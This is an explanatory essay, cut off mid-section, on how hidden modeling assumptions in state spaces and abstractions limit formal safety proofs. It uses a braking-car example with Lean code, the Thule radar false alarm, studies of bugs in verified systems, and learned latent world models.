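# Modeling assumptions hidden in a formal model's state space, time model and abstractions

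## What a safety proof says about a model and what it says about the world

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system has some property. Engineers have used it on flight controls and processor designs, and some AI researchers would like to use it on AI systems. A proof must be about mathematical objects, so anyone writing one must first describe the system and its surroundings mathematically. They must decide which quantities to include, how finely to divide them, how to represent time and which influences to leave out. Each of these modeling choices is harmless only as long as the world meets some condition. If the proof does not include that condition among its premises, the condition is an implicit modeling assumption. When such an assumption is false, the guarantee can fail even though every step of the proof is correct.

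### A braking car

A car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) toward a fixed obstacle. A program checks the distance to the obstacle every 0.1 seconds and can apply the brakes at each check. The brakes slow the car at 8 m/s² and, once applied, stay on until it stops.

The model of this situation tracks two state variables, the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. A state is one value for each of them, such as 40 m and 20 m/s, and the state space is the set of all such combinations. A transition is a step from the state at one check to the state at the next. While the car cruises, a transition reduces the distance by 2 m and leaves the speed unchanged. While it brakes, a transition reduces the distance by 0.1v − 0.04 meters and the speed by 0.8 m/s.

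The car needs v²/(2 × 8) = 400/16 = 25 m to stop from 20 m/s. A program that waited for a reading of 25 m could brake too late, because the car covers 2 m between checks. The designer therefore adds 2 m and has the program brake at the first check that shows 27 m or less.

A safety specification formally defines which behaviors are acceptable. Here, the specification is that d stays above zero. The claim to prove is that a car starting beyond 27 m always meets it.

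The proof starts from the first check that shows 27 m or less. There must be one, because the distance falls by 2 m between checks until the car brakes. At the previous check the distance was more than 27 m, so at this one it is more than 25 m. The car brakes at once, uses 25 m, and stops short of the obstacle. It never rolls backward or speeds up again, so the distance is never smaller than it is at the stop. For instance, a car that starts at 100 m gets readings of 100, 98 and so on down to 28 and 26, brakes at 26, and stops with 1 m to spare. One that starts at 101.2 m brakes at 25.2 m and stops with 20 cm to spare.

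In practice a verifier, usually a piece of software, does this work. There are infinitely many starting distances, so instead of trying each one, it can check that a condition holds at the start and that no transition can break it. For the car the condition is d > v²/16, meaning the car always has more road than it needs to stop. A start beyond 27 m satisfies it. A cruising step begins above 27 m and so ends above 25 m, the distance needed to stop from 20 m/s. A braking step lowers d and v²/16 by the same amount, 0.1v − 0.04, so the margin between them does not change. A car with more road than it needs to stop has not hit anything, so these checks prove that the car hits nothing in any run the model allows.

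### Two claims in one sentence

Anyone who concludes from this proof that the car is safe is relying on two claims. The first, which the proof establishes, is that no sequence of transitions in the model leads from a start beyond 27 m to the obstacle. The second is that the actual car behaves like the model in the respects that matter, and the proof contains no evidence about this.

Only some differences between the car and the model matter. The car's color is irrelevant, and braking harder than 8 m/s² only shortens the stopping distance. But if the car actually travels at 21 m/s, it needs 441/16, or about 27.6 m, to stop. The program never leaves it that much room, so it hits the obstacle every time. If it begins braking 26 m away, for example, it hits the obstacle at 5 m/s. The proof is still correct, because its theorem is about a car traveling at 20 m/s.

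The speed is a number in the model, so a skeptical reader can ask for measurements to support it. Other conditions are harder to spot because the modeler never wrote them down. The model has no variable for slope, which amounts to assuming that the road is level, and its transitions are defined so that the brakes grip at the instant of the check.

### A guarantee relative to a world model

The gap between the two claims matters for AI because one research program proposes to base the safety of powerful systems on proofs of this kind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that testing can find dangerous behavior but cannot show that none remains, and that developers of high-risk systems should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee.

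Under their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs change its surroundings. A safety specification encodes which effects society will accept. A verifier guarantees that the system satisfies the specification "with respect to the world model". This guarantee may be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges as computation increases. Under the definition, the world model should also cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

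The appendix to the paper has a more formal version. Let S be the set of world states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. A policy π, which stands for the AI system, chooses actions in light of past observations and actions. The world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

which takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what the system observes next and which state comes next. The specification assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. The braking car fits this scheme as a very simple case. Its actions are braking and not braking, its observation is the distance reading, and the model returns a single distribution with all its weight on one next state.

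The verifier takes only π and m as inputs, and it could not take the world itself. The prose definition requires the model to cover every relevant effect, but the formal definition does not. This requirement is the second claim about the car, restated as a duty of whoever builds the model.

The guarantee would have to cover much less to avoid depending on a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish specifications about a system's inputs and outputs from specifications about outcomes. One can prove from the code alone that the program commands braking whenever the reading is 27 m or less, because that claim concerns only inputs and outputs. A proof that the car does not hit the obstacle concerns an outcome, so it needs some account of brakes and motion.

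They also don't ask for a complete model of the world. They write that the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system will operate, and they rank ways of building world models by how much safety each would bring if it worked. Their sketch of a world model for a self-driving car includes the vehicle's other components, other road users, the weather, the time of day and models of human preferences, whereas the braking example has only two variables. They answer the objection that such a model will be wrong somewhere partly by arguing that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and "a world model simply makes these assumptions explicit". This is plainly right for the 20 m/s, but much less clearly right for the level road, which the model assumes only by having no variable for slope.

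### The moon over Greenland

The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith raised this difficulty about ordinary programs in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. Governments were then discussing systems in which computers would decide within seconds whether to launch missiles, and Smith argued that proofs of correctness would not make such systems trustworthy.

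Smith began by observing that a designer first forms a model of the problem and then writes the program in that model's terms. Every model is partial. A model for drug dosing, for example, includes the patient's weight but leaves out the patient's taste in music. Smith did not consider this a defect, because nobody could think or compute without leaving things out. But a computer that lands planes or doses patients acts in the whole world, including the parts its designers left out. He had once seen a tractor caught halfway across an intersection when the light turned green for cross-traffic, because the people who set the signals had assumed faster vehicles.

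There are two relationships to get right, one between the program and the model and one between the model and the world. A correctness proof shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification. Since designers write both the program and the specification in terms of the same model, the proof concerns only the first relationship. Smith wrote that nobody had a theory of the second. He wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

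The definition of guaranteed safe AI makes this limit explicit, since its guarantee is relative to a world model. Smith observed that the model behind a program is usually purely abstract, with nothing for anyone to examine. Dalrymple and colleagues improve on this by asking for a world model that is a mathematical object in its own right, which outsiders can audit.

Smith distinguished two ways in which a program proven correct can still go wrong. In the first, the specification doesn't capture what its author wanted. For example, someone specifies a program that splits a number C into A and B with A × B = C, proves it correct, enters 14, and gets back 1 and 14. Smith valued attempts at proof because they often expose such mistakes by forcing people to spell out the model they are using. In the second, the model doesn't match the world, and Smith's example was a false alarm.

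On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The radar was picking up a reflection from the risen moon. According to Smith, the program had not failed in terms of its model, but the model left out the moon. He argued that there is no reason to think a formal specification and a proof of correctness would have accounted for the moon, because the same people would have written the specification with the same assumptions about the sky.

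The official record supports the core of the story. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a study for the US Air Defense Command, gives the same date, a few days after the station first became operational, and reports an alarm at level five, then the highest. Smith attributes the calm response to the officers' common sense, since the system was new, tensions were not especially high, and Khrushchev was in New York. In Ray's account, the staff treated the alarm as false because no predicted points of impact followed, a detail that *Time* also reported. Both explanations may well be true. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, adds that the system put the certainty of an attack at 99.9 percent. Ray's history does not include that figure, but if it is right, the probability held only relative to a model that left out the moon.

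The designers had also considered false alarms from the sky. The Air Force's 1957 requirement, as Ray summarizes it, called for a system that would reject those caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. On the screens, the moon's echo looked the same as one from within the radar's range, but in principle the delay could distinguish them. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, the moon's echo came back after 2.6 seconds, whereas an echo from the edge of the radar's range, some 2,500 nautical miles by Ray's figures, takes about 0.03 seconds.

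Engineers then kept moon echoes out of the computer for good. Test equipment and vehicles near the antennas caused the next false alarms. Orbiting satellites and their debris caused more, which a modification in July 1961 dealt with. Each repair worked, but each came after an alarm. Thompson's *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, whose title echoes Smith's closing words, distinguishes systems that can be repaired after they fail from those that may not be. A billing program that sends out a demand for £0.00 is a nuisance that someone fixes, but a false alarm in a system that launches missiles on its own warning may leave nobody to fix it.

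### How far the argument reaches

Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, argued that Smith's conclusion was too sweeping. Some programs only do mathematics, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, so there is no gap between the model and its subject, apart from faults in the hardware. Ladkin also argued that if people had access to the world only through models, they could never tell whether a model resembled the world. Yet they do tell, as when an engineer compares a wind-tunnel model with the real airplane. That seems right, and it means that evidence can support or undermine the second claim about the car, even though the claim can't be proved.

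Ladkin also objected to Smith's claim that every abstraction does some violence to its subject. He replied that leaving things out need not make a description false. His jacket is red whether or not he mentions its size and buttons. This holds for a description of a single moment. "The car is 40 m from the obstacle" is true or false regardless of the slope of the road. But someone who writes a transition, such as one in which a car at 40 m and 20 m/s will be at 38 m a tenth of a second later, is claiming that distance and speed are enough to determine what happens next. Leaving out the slope then amounts to claiming that it makes no difference, which can be false.

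Ladkin put missile warning and drug dosing among the cases where nobody can establish precisely that a system does what its users intend. For unreliable hardware, though, he proposed a logical device that can be applied more widely than he applied it. Instead of proving P, one proves "either the hardware has failed, or P". For the car, the theorem becomes "either the brakes deliver less than 8 m/s², or the car does not hit the obstacle". One can treat the speed and the slope in the same way. Each assumption then becomes a premise in the formal language, which a reviewer can question and which software that tracks a proof's dependencies can list. But somebody has to think of the condition first, and the people who wrote the warning system's requirement had thought of meteors but not of every condition that mattered.

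## What dependency tools list and why modeling choices escape them

A dependency tool reports which axioms, premises or constraints a proof used. For example, Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking proofs. Its command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, prints every axiom the theorem depends on. According to the *Axioms* chapter of Lean's official manual, this includes axioms used indirectly, through other theorems. Many other verifiers give an automatic solver the known facts and the negation of the claim, and ask whether all of these can hold at once. If they can't, the claim follows from the facts, and the solver can return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of these constraints that can't all hold together. The proof needs none of the facts outside the core.

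### The braking car in Lean

The braking car takes only a few lines. The code below is close to real Lean, with dots in place of the proof.

```
structure State where
  d : ℝ            -- distance to the obstacle, in m
  v : ℝ            -- speed, in m/s

axiom a : ℝ        -- deceleration under braking, in m/s²
axiom a_eq : a = 8

def step (s : State) : State :=
  if s.v = 0 then s
  else if s.d ≤ 27 then ⟨s.d - (0.1 * s.v - 0.005 * a), s.v - 0.1 * a⟩
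  else ⟨s.d - 0.1 * s.v, s.v⟩

theorem no_collision (d₀ : ℝ) (far : d₀ > 27) (n : ℕ) :
    (step^[n] ⟨d₀, 20⟩).d > 0 := ...
```

`State` is the type of all pairs of a distance and a speed. The two axioms postulate a number `a` and set it to 8. The function `step` computes the state at the next check. A stopped car stays where it is, a moving car at 27 m or less brakes, and any other car cruises. With `a` equal to 8, the braking line subtracts the same amounts as before. The theorem is that a car starting beyond 27 m at 20 m/s still has a positive distance after any number n of steps.

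For this theorem, `#print axioms no_collision` would print something like:

```
'no_collision' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound, a, a_eq]
```

The first three are standard axioms of Lean's logic, and only `a` and `a_eq` concern the car. `State` and `step` are missing because they are definitions, and the list exists to catch bad axioms and unfinished proofs. A false axiom can invalidate any result that depends on it, and the manual uses one to prove that 2 equals 5. A definition only names something, so it can't introduce a contradiction.

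Lean's developers don't claim more than that for the command. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. It advises anyone with doubts about the meaning to read the statement and all the definitions it refers to. The course page *Can you prove that a proof doesn’t use a specific axiom?* (2026) explains that the command examines the proof's syntax tree rather than its logical content, so its output depends on how the modeler writes the model. If someone had typed the resulting numbers, 0.8 and 0.04, directly into `step`, the car in the model would behave identically, but the list would contain nothing about cars.

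### A test for implicit modeling assumptions

An implicit modeling assumption is the unstated condition that makes a modeling choice harmless. For `State`, it is roughly that distance and speed are enough to determine what happens next. The assumption fails when two cars are both at 40 m and 20 m/s, but one is on a level road and the other is going downhill.

One can tell such an assumption from a stated one by trying to delete or negate it in the model's own language. Both are possible for `a_eq`. Without that line, the definitions still make sense but the proof fails. Replacing it with `a = 5` gives another consistent model, in which the car needs 40 m to stop and hits the obstacle.

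It doesn't work for `State`. No line contains the assumption that distance and speed are enough, so there is nothing to delete. One can try to write its negation, that two situations agree in distance and speed but differ in what happens next:

```
∃ s t : State, s.d = t.d ∧ s.v = t.v ∧ step s ≠ step t
```

This statement is well-formed, but Lean can refute it without any premise about cars, because two states with the same distance and speed are the same state, and a function gives the same output for the same input. The difference between the two roads is possible in the world but contradictory in the model. To allow for it, the modeler has to add a variable to the type or change the semantics so that `step` can have more than one outcome. In general, a modeler can delete or negate a stated assumption in the model's own language, but can undo a modeling choice only by changing the language,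 the types or the semantics.

A single line can contain both a stated assumption and a less visible one. *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems* (Harel, Aßmann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the conspicuous assumption that a constant has a certain value from the less visible assumption that this value applies everywhere the constant is used. Here, the axiom `a_eq` states the value, but `a` has the same value at every point on the road because its type is a single real number. Negating `a = 8` can only give `a` a different single value, so it can't represent a road with a dry stretch and an icy one.

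Occasionally even new types are not enough. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a project on whether language models can fix real software issues with machine-checked proofs, needed manual modeling for a few issues. One involved a side effect that depended on when a program imports a module. The project's partial-correctness logic, which concerns only the results of programs that finish, could not express that side effect.

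The argument that dependency tools miss modeling choices then runs as follows:

1. A dependency tool reports items that someone wrote in the formal language and that the proof used.
2. The condition that makes a modeling choice harmless is usually not among the items anyone wrote, and often the language can't express it.
3. Such a condition therefore doesn't appear in the report.
4. It can be false while every reported item is true.
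5. So someone can check every item in the report, find all of them true, and still have a system that lacks the property.

Dependency tools may list definitions as well as assumptions, because solvers receive both as constraints. *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects* (Brugger, Keusch and colleagues, 2026) describes a dependency analysis built for the verifier Viper and extended to Gobra, a verifier for Go programs. The analysis follows assumptions through method calls and data-structure invariants, where earlier tools could lose track of them. It also records facts from the program's own statements, such as the equation created by an assignment. A similar tool for the car could list the equation by which cruising reduces the distance by 0.1v, but nothing in the equation would show the reader that slope is missing. The paper also proposes a progress measure for managing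 projects, which reaches 100% when the specifications cover every statement and the proofs depend on no assumptions. The measure seems useful for that purpose, but a project could score 100% with a false implicit modeling assumption.

Every item on the list can be true while an unlisted condition is false. Suppose the road runs downhill and levels off 50 m before the obstacle. The car starts at 20 m/s, speeds up to 21 m/s on the slope, and then brakes on level ground at exactly 8 m/s². Both listed axioms about the car are true, but it hits the obstacle, as any car going 21 m/s does under this program.

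### Turning a choice into a premise

An engineer could reply that any of these choices can become a premise. The modeler only has to enlarge the state. For road friction, measured here by the deceleration it allows, the changes are small:

```
structure State where
  d : ℝ
  v : ℝ
  f : ℝ                      -- deceleration the road allows, in m/s²

axiom next_f : State → ℝ     -- the value of f at the next check
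axiom f_constant : ∀ s, next_f s = s.f
```

The function `step` now uses `s.f` in place of `a` and sets the new friction to `next_f s`. The theorem is about a car whose friction `f` starts at 8. The proof uses the axiom `f_constant` to show that friction stays at 8, so `#print axioms` lists it.

A reviewer who sees `f_constant` can ask what happens when it starts to rain. The modeler can then replace it with an axiom under which friction drops and find that the theorem fails. The tool can also show that a proof doesn't use a premise. In an example from Brugger and colleagues, a method that adds up the whole numbers to n requires n to be at most 1,000, and the analysis shows that no part of the proof uses this requirement. Similarly, if a proof in the enlarged model did not use `f_constant`, leaving friction out would have been harmless for that theorem. This is one way to test a modeling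 choice, and the same procedure works for slope, slow brakes and a moving obstacle.

The objection is right that any single modeling choice can be turned into a premise by enlarging the model, but the enlarged model contains new choices. It gives all four wheels the same friction, and it makes the next value of f depend only on distance, speed and current friction, which leaves out the weather. So it doesn't follow that there is one model in which every choice is a premise.

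The modeler could add a single axiom that the real car's successive states always follow `step`. In a sense this would complete the list, because the axiom would be false whenever an omission made the real car depart from the model. But every theorem about the car would depend on that axiom, and a reviewer would learn from it only that the model has to be right. The axiom resembles Ladkin's device with the first half left vague, as in "either something unforeseen happens, or the car does not hit the obstacle."

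A premise about an effect is a better compromise because it covers causes the modeler didn't think of. For example, "The car always slows at 8 m/s² or more when it brakes" covers wet leaves, worn tires and a slope under the last 27 m. But someone has to test this premise, and a tester who uses only a dry, level track will find it true. The tester therefore still has to think of conditions like wet leaves.

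Careful review doesn't remove the need either. Harel and colleagues point out that experts who examine a state machine may focus on checking what is there and not notice that a whole aspect is absent, since little in the diagram reminds them of it. A model of a road might omit lane widths, for instance, which suggests that a self-driving car can treat all lanes alike. A reviewer can confirm that every rule about lanes is correct without considering their widths.

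### The qualification problem

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, ran into the same limit when he tried to express common-sense knowledge in logic. He called it the qualification problem. His example was the rule that someone can use a rowboat to cross a river. This is true only if the boat has oars and rowlocks, they are unbroken, and they fit each other. One can add these conditions to the rule, but people will always be able to think of another. With enough conditions, the rule becomes useless because nobody could check them all before crossing.

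The car has the same difficulty. The road must be level and its friction constant, the brake fluid must not boil, and no truck may push the car from behind. Adding friction to `State` deals with only one of these conditions, and there is no obvious end to the others that could be listed.

McCarthy's remedy, published in 1980, was a form of reasoning called circumscription. Roughly, the rule becomes "the boat can cross unless something prevents it", and the reasoner assumes that the only obstacles are those the known facts imply. If it later learns of a leak, it withdraws the conclusion. This is sensible when the reasoner can recover from a mistake, but it is a much weaker basis for a safety guarantee, because it amounts to assuming that the list of things that can go wrong is already complete.

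Engineers can shorten the list of qualifications by controlling a system's surroundings, so a train on a fenced track needs fewer than a car on a public road. Verified software offers some evidence of how much unlisted conditions matter in practice.

### Where verified systems fail

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. In each system, several servers follow a protocol to keep their copies of the same data consistent. The researchers read the code and specifications, tested the servers with a faulty network and file system, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the thin and mostly unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and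 two in the specifications. The researchers found none in the protocols in more than eight months of searching.

Some of the 11 were ordinary programming mistakes in unverified code. In Verdi, for example, a client could insert extra commands into a request because the program mishandled line breaks. Others came from false assumptions about the environment the code ran in. Chapar's algorithms needed a reliable network, but its servers communicated through UDP, an internet protocol that can lose and duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could bring back an old value, so that a client saw the reply to a request but not the request itself. The developers correctly answered that the guarantee holds if the communication properties in the semantics hold. The condition was therefore part of the formal definition of how messages travel, so a list of axioms would leave it out.

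A crash in Verdi is the clearest case of an implicit modeling assumption. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another had to build a list of the missing entries. The function that built the list came from verified code, but it used up the stack, a limited area of memory for unfinished function calls. The proofs did not account for stack memory. The assumption that there is enough stack meets the test for a modeling choice, since nobody could have negated it without first adding memory to the semantics. Fonseca and colleagues thought the bug would be hard to fix for much the same reason.

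The study also gives a good reason to verify software. Of 555 sampled bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, 12 concerned the protocols. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. They also advise caution in generalizing from three systems and 16 bugs.

AI agents now write large verified programs, and recent cases mostly fit the same pattern, though they are individual cases rather than a new survey. Ten agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. The 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break it by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of altered inputs. About 106 million runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find a crash in the unverified code that reads archive files. They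 also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the unverified code that every Lean program needs to run. When a program requested an enormous array, the runtime's size calculation could wrap around to a small number, so the runtime reserved only about 23 bytes.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a project to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel, in which agents produced about 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of code. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal model of the RISC-V processor it runs on. Writing proofs can therefore help find mistakes in a model, as Smith believed. The theorems still depend on the rest of the hardware model, including its account of shared memory and peripheral devices.

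Relying on an axiom list also means relying on the kernel, which can have bugs. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a kernel flaw, fixed in July, through which a malicious program could get a proof of any theorem accepted. By contrast, the serious tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were outside the part of the verifier that does the reasoning.

In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe a different gap in OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and Theorem that covers 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. The project starts from fuzz harnesses, short programs that developers already use to feed random data to a library. An agent proves that the harness does not crash on any input below 64 MB. But a harness usually makes one fixed series of calls, so the proof covers only that way of using the library.

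They illustrate this with an invented library for reading a stream of data. Its harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it, and the proof succeeds. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream gets 16 bytes from beyond the end. The harness contains no second read, so the theorem does not cover this mistake. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that allow any legal series of calls, which enlarges the model much as adding friction to the car does. They have released such harnesses for 29 libraries as open challenges because the proofs are harder. Each proof must cover series of any length and all the state the library keeps between calls. Someone also has to decide which calls are legal, and in their workflow AI agents extract those rules from the code and documentation. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), on AI agents that build verified checkers, identifies a similar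 risk. Even when machines check the code, the proofs and the solvers, the guarantee rests on specifications that agents also write.

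## State variables: what a model can and cannot tell apart

All situations with the same values for the chosen state variables become one state in the model. In the braking car's model, the state "26 m and 20 m/s" covers red and blue cars, level and sloping roads, and dry and wet roads, and the same transition applies to all of them. Omitting the car's color is harmless, but the guarantee may not hold on a wet road.

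### When one state can stand for many situations

Write φ(w) for the state that the model assigns to a situation w. Treating situations as one state is harmless if any two situations w and w′ with φ(w) = φ(w′) meet two requirements:

1. The specification gives the same verdict on both. If one is a collision, so is the other.
2. For every action, the situations that can follow w have the same states as the situations that can follow w′.

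If both requirements hold, and the model's transitions lead to exactly the states in the second one, then every step of the real car matches a transition in the model. A real run that ended in a collision would therefore match a model run that did too, and the proof shows that the model has no such run.

The situations may still differ in ways that never affect the verdict. For example, one car may be red and the other blue, but their distances and speeds stay equal after every step. The second requirement is stricter than a safety proof needs, because a model may allow extra next states as long as it includes all the real ones.

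Several fields use versions of this condition. A model has the Markov property if the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A Markov decision process is a model with this property that also gives a reward for each state and action. A state abstraction maps the states of such a process to a smaller set. Bisimulation is the strict condition under which an abstraction loses nothing that matters. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines two states as equivalent when every action gives them the same immediate reward and the same probability of moving to each group of equivalent states. Replacing the reward with the specification's verdict, and the probability of reaching each group with whether it can be reached at all, gives the two requirements above.

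In an example from *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019), two rooms with equally dirty dishes in the same places count as one state, even if their wallpaper differs. This depends on the task, since the wallpaper would matter to a robot that redecorates.

Bisimulation is a relation between states already listed in a model. Software can check whether dropping a variable for wetness would make a difference, but only if the model had one to begin with. Otherwise there are no wet and dry states to compare.

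### The wet road

Suppose the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s² instead of 8. From 20 m/s, the car now needs 400/10 = 40 m to stop. The program still brakes at the first check that shows 27 m or less, so braking starts 25 to 27 m from the obstacle. Braking over d meters lowers v² by 10d, so v² is still between 130 and 150 when the car reaches the obstacle. The car hits it at 11.4 to 12.2 m/s, or more than 40 km/h.

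The second requirement fails at the first braking step. A car at 26 m and 20 m/s that brakes for 0.1 seconds reaches 24.04 m and 19.2 m/s on a dry road, but 24.025 m and 19.5 m/s on a wet one. The Markov property fails too, because the current distance and speed leave out how much the last braking step slowed the car. If it took off only 0.5 m/s, we can predict that the next step will do the same.

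The stated value of 8 is false on this road. On a partly wet road it is right in places, and the model fails because it uses one constant for the whole road. Each dry meter of braking lowers v² by 16 and each wet meter lowers it by 10, and v² must fall by 400 for the car to stop. In the most favorable case, the car starts braking at 27 m, which is enough to lower v² by 432 on a dry road. Each wet meter reduces that total by 6, so the car hits the obstacle if more than 5.3 m of the 27 are wet. A car that brakes at 26 m and crosses 10 m of wet road hits the obstacle at 6.6 m/s.

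A single braking deceleration could still support a valid proof if it were the lowest value anywhere on the road. With 5 m/s² and braking from 42 m, the car stops in time whether the road is dry, wet or mixed.

### Other ways to merge situations

The constant is one of several forms of hidden assumption that Harel and colleagues describe. Another comes from dividing things into classes that can't overlap. A traffic simulation might sort everything into road users and stationary obstacles, but a house on the back of a truck is both. The braking example defines the obstacle as fixed. Suppose it is a house on a truck reversing toward the car at 1 m/s. The truck covers 2.5 m in the 2.5 seconds the car takes to stop. Together they need 27.5 m, but the program never leaves more than 27 m, so they collide.

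The lanes without widths, mentioned earlier, are missing an attribute. A controller that keeps a 2 m wide car within half a meter of the lane's center needs a lane at least 3 m wide, so it works in a lane of 3.5 m and fails in one of 2.8 m. A model with no variable for width can't distinguish these lanes. Harel and colleagues also note that rules for city driving usually assume that road users move in two dimensions and don't fly. A model that records position with two coordinates puts a car on a bridge and a car under it in the same place.

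Statecharts, which are diagrams of how a system behaves, let a modeler split a state into regions that run in parallel. One region might record whether a bus is moving and another whether its doors are open. This gives four combinations, including a moving bus with open doors. According to Harel and colleagues, such a split may imply either that every reachable combination is safe or that something unspecified prevents the unsafe ones. A reviewer who reads each region alone can find it complete.

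They also describe conditions that a program checks in some places but not in others. A reader can't tell from the code whether the developer thought the condition was always true there, thought it was always false or irrelevant, or forgot it. For example, the car's program checks the distance but never checks whether the sensor is working. The designer may have known of a separate system that stops the car when the sensor fails, or nobody may have thought about sensor failure.

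A model may also fix the number of objects. The braking car's state contains only one distance, so it can't also represent a dog that runs out in front of the obstacle. Any model with a fixed number of slots can run out of them, whatever its size. In an example from *Switching Attention in Time-Varying Environments via Bayesian Inference of Abstractions* (2022), an abstraction reduces a robot's full state to one person's position relative to the robot. That is harmless as long as nobody else affects what the robot should do. A modeler can instead use a list of any length, but then the proof has to hold for every length.

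In all these cases, somebody could name the missing variable once the problem came up. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) argue in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that this may not always be possible. Formal verification has had much of its success with systems such as device drivers, which interact with their environment through a well-defined interface. For an autonomous vehicle in rush-hour traffic, they write, it may be impossible even to define precisely all the environment variables a model needs. They list other drivers' intentions and driving styles among the things a vehicle might track, but it isn't obvious what values a variable for driving style should take.

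Seshia and colleagues propose that a system should work out which assumptions about its environment are enough to guarantee the specification, and then monitor them while it runs. It could monitor a condition like "the car ahead brakes no harder than 8 m/s²". But the assumptions would be about what the vehicle's sensors measure and the other features it tracks, so the method doesn't by itself add a variable that nobody thought to track.

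### Requirements that nobody can write down

Modelers write specifications in terms of the model's variables, so a missing variable also limits what they can require. Brat, Bushnell and colleagues met this problem with a NASA simulation of a twin-engine airliner (*Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System*, 2015). The simulation had no written requirements, so the team wrote 20 for the guidance system, starting from federal regulations and Boeing 737 training manuals.

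The team could not formalize three of these requirements at all, which concerned components that the simulation did not include, such as spoilers, the wing panels that slow an aircraft by reducing lift. One of the three required that the guidance function be able to deploy the spoilers automatically to limit speed in a descent.

Another requirement was that the guidance system be able to climb at a defined rate. The team did not describe the aircraft's physics mathematically, so they defined climbing at a rate by the commands the control system sends, and assumed that the lower-level controllers and the physics would turn those commands into a climb. Aerospace experts confirmed this assumption, but nobody proved it. The team had replaced a specification about an outcome with one about inputs and outputs. All the requirements except six on the autopilot's modes and two on operational limits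 needed assumptions about the physics.

The missing spoiler variable was easier to notice than missing friction, because trying to write the requirement exposed it. The requirement that the distance stay above zero mentions only distance, so a model without friction can still express it. Writing a specification reveals missing variables that the specification mentions, but not those that only affect whether the system meets it.

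### Learned variables without names

So far, people have chosen the variables, and some world models for robots still work this way. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a robotics tutorial, describes models that explicitly represent object positions, velocities, masses and friction coefficients. Engineers reconstruct a scene in simulation and adjust the parameters until the simulation matches real recordings. A reviewer can read the list of variables and ask what is missing.

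In many newer systems, a neural network produces the variables. An encoder turns camera images and other readings into a latent state, a list of perhaps 20 or 200 unnamed numbers, and a second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that the physical content of such a state may not be directly visible. A dependency tool wouldn't help much, because at best it could list the network's weights, which nobody can compare with a physical object such as a road.

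Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, define a state as the quantities needed to predict a system's future or its reward. They argue that hand-chosen variables produce known unknowns. For example, an engineer who can't measure a speed can still keep a range of possible values for it. A learned state, however, may omit a quantity without anyone noticing. The contrast is real but a little too favorable to hand-chosen variables, since the designer of the braking car also left out friction without noticing. Still, a designer's list of variables gives people somewhere to look for what is missing.

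### What determines the learned variables

The architecture, the training objective and the data determine what a latent state contains. The architecture sets which readings the encoder receives and how many numbers it can output. Within those limits, training keeps whatever lowers the error the objective measures.

A simple objective is to predict the next latent state. Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, do this by predicting the encoding of the next observation instead of the observation itself. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that, with this objective alone, an encoder that maps everything to zero makes every prediction correct. The resulting single-state model meets the second requirement for harmless merging, because every situation is followed by the same state, but it fails the first, because it merges crashing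 with not crashing. Developers add terms to the objective to prevent this collapse, but those terms don't ensure that the encoder keeps any particular quantity.

Other models learn to predict rewards, so they keep the information that rewards depend on. Wang and colleagues distinguish information sufficient for a task from information sufficient for safety. Two histories can lead to the same expected reward but differ in information the system needs to choose a safe action.

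*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tests what an encoder discards. In the simulation, a planner steers a ball through a maze with a randomly placed block. The block is visible in the camera images, but the measurements cover only the ball's position and velocity. A safety filter checks each planned action and brakes the ball if it classifies the action as unsafe. The filter's only information about the scene is the latent state, so if two scenes have the same latent state, the filter must make the same decision in both for the same planned action.

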